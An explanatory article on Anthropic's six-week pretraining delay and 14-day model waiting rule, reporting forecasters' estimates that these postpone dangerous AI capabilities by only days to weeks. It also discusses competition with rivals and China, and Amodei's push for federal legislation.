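Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree about its effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

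The estimate comes from a computer model in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The forecasters compare when AI reaches a given capability in the model with and without a policy. Because they are unsure about many of the inputs, the comparison gives a wide range of answers, and they report the middle one.

A result of 2.5 days means that the six-week postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only about 6% of its length. The main reason is that Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping research. Its staff can spend the six weeks looking for better methods with the models they already have. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found, so the resulting model may be better than if training had started in November.

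The 14-day rule has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how long such waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first two columns of results below are Lifland's, and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

| Waiting period before a new model can help develop the next | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
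|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in Lifland's figures), as Amodei wants Congress to require | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Even these delays are modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The 14-day figures also depend on the rule staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

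All of these numbers depend on a model that nobody can yet check against the events it predicts. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. A reader who doubts that AI will speed up research so dramatically has reason to be cautious about the exact figures, but the basic point that postponing one training run is different from stopping research needs few assumptions.

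The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Better alignment could also make the next model safer without delaying it. An outsider would need to know how much protection Anthropic added, and whether the company would have done so anyway while training the model, to judge these benefits.

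Competitors limit the effect further. As in the race model, a company with a small lead can't wait long before another passes it. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead. If OpenAI or Google then reaches the same capability first, Anthropic's caution has more effect on which company gets there first than on when the capability arrives.

China is further behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. American companies also give Chinese developers less to copy when they hold models back. The article therefore concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead, though limits on computing power or automated research would shrink it.

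### Example and legislation

Amodei justifies the delay more by its effect on other people than by the days it gains. He says that since founding Anthropic, he has asked recruits who join because of something responsible the company does to give that reason to the employers they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in doing the same. He also argues that voluntary action will never be enough and that only a law can bind everyone.

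There is some evidence that companies copy one another in this way. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access that employees have, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praises both commitments but says that neither company has provided everything that employee-like access suggests. He also points out that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages its rivals to do the same.

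If Amodei's example makes a law even slightly more likely, that could matter more than his own delay. Suppose that a 60-day waiting period for every American company would postpone fully automated AI research by 60 days, and that his example raises the chance of such a law by five percentage points. The expected postponement is three days, about as much as from the pretraining delay. If his example raises the chance by 20 points, it is 12 days. These chances are invented, and nobody has measured his real influence on Congress. But the estimate of two to three days leaves out any such influence, so it doesn't settle whether the decision was worthwhile.

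Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before companies train or use a new frontier model, require outside tests, and let the government block dangerous models. Lifland supports these measures but thinks Amodei is too optimistic about what the United States can achieve alone. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

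Other people were also pushing for legislation. Jasmine Sun, a speaker on ChinaTalk, thought Sanders had probably done more than anyone to persuade the American left that the danger from AI was real. Public anger about data centres had already made politicians pay attention, and safety researchers were appearing on Joe Rogan's and Tucker Carlson's popular shows. Congress might therefore act even if Amodei had written nothing. His most distinctive contribution was to ask for legal limits on his own company while it was among the leaders of the AI race, which makes it harder for opponents to claim that only outsiders want such limits.

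No such law existed by early December. Until Congress passes one, Anthropic can end the 14-day experiment at any time. Amodei has said he will extend the pretraining delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety by January.
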